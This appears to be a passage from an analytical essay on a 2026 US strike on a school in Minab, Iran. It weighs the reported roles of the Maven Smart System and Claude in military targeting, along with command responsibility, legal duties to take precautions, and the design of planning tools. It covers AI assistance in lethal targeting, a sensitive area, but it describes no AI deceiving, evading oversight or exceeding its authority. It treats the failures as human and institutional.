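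The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school had its own website and that satellite images examined by Amnesty International show a wall separating it from the compound by 2016. US military records still listed the site as military. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

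The US military used AI in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that the Maven Smart System had combined data on enemy positions and identified which unit could best strike a target. He said it also generated courses of action for strike units, including attack vectors and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley thus stated publicly that software had generated plans in a real war, but the plans were for single strikes, and he gave no figures on their quality. In that account, he did not say that Maven had planned the strike on Minab.

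Anthropic's language model Claude also worked with Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications. The New York Times (2026) reports that it did not create targets directly but helped identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

The best evidence on AI's role at Minab comes from anonymous officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, preparing a list of proposed targets could take hours in earlier wars, but much of this work took minutes with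 Maven, and no one from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams. Both articles draw on Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that supplying accurate data and spotting faults in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Former military officials took a similar view in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blaming people and stale data. These accounts conflict less with the investigators' reported findings than the headlines suggest, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something it was not built for. Nothing public establishes that an AI system selected the school or decided to attack it. It is also unclear whether any person checked the target against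 recent images.

By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released its report on the Iran school strike. Advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

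Under military doctrine, Admiral Brad Cooper is responsible for what Central Command did because he commands it, regardless of that report or what his staff expected of Maven. He has said that humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. But his responsibility does not extend to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is outside his command and reportedly supplied the outdated information, or to the administration, which had demanded the overwhelming assault that hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

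Article 57 does not bind the United States as a treaty, but the customary duty to take feasible precautions does. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take them. The case for this is strong because the school was a fixed building and the attackers chose when the war would begin. If, hypothetically, an analyst needed two hours to compare old and new images of a site, 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. The military may have had fewer qualified people available, but a shortage of time that an attacker has created is a poor excuse for skipping a practicable check.

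Criminal liability is less certain. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. The White House rejected the finding. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. War crimes generally require more than an honest mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. To hold a superior liable under command responsibility, a court would first have to find that a subordinate had committed a crime. Neither Maven nor the company that built it could be that subordinate. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) reexamined the evidence to determine whether the strike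 had violated humanitarian law.

Minab is a poor example of the gap that Matthias described, because nothing in the public account depends on a learning machine behaving unpredictably. The officials describe an older kind of failure, in which each group could assume that another had done the check. The analyst had recorded the change, the targeting staff trusted the database or expected the software to find errors in it, and the supplier considered errors in the data someone else's problem. If the final report concentrates on staff who relied too much on AI, it may spare the people who set the pace and cut the reviewers, which would be the injustice that Elish describes.

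A planning tool that met the five requirements might have helped. Showing when someone last confirmed the site's use would have revealed an old date, even if the tool had no connection to the analyst's 2019 notes. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. It has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the war, but someone with authority would have had to ask for it and give officers time to act on what it found.
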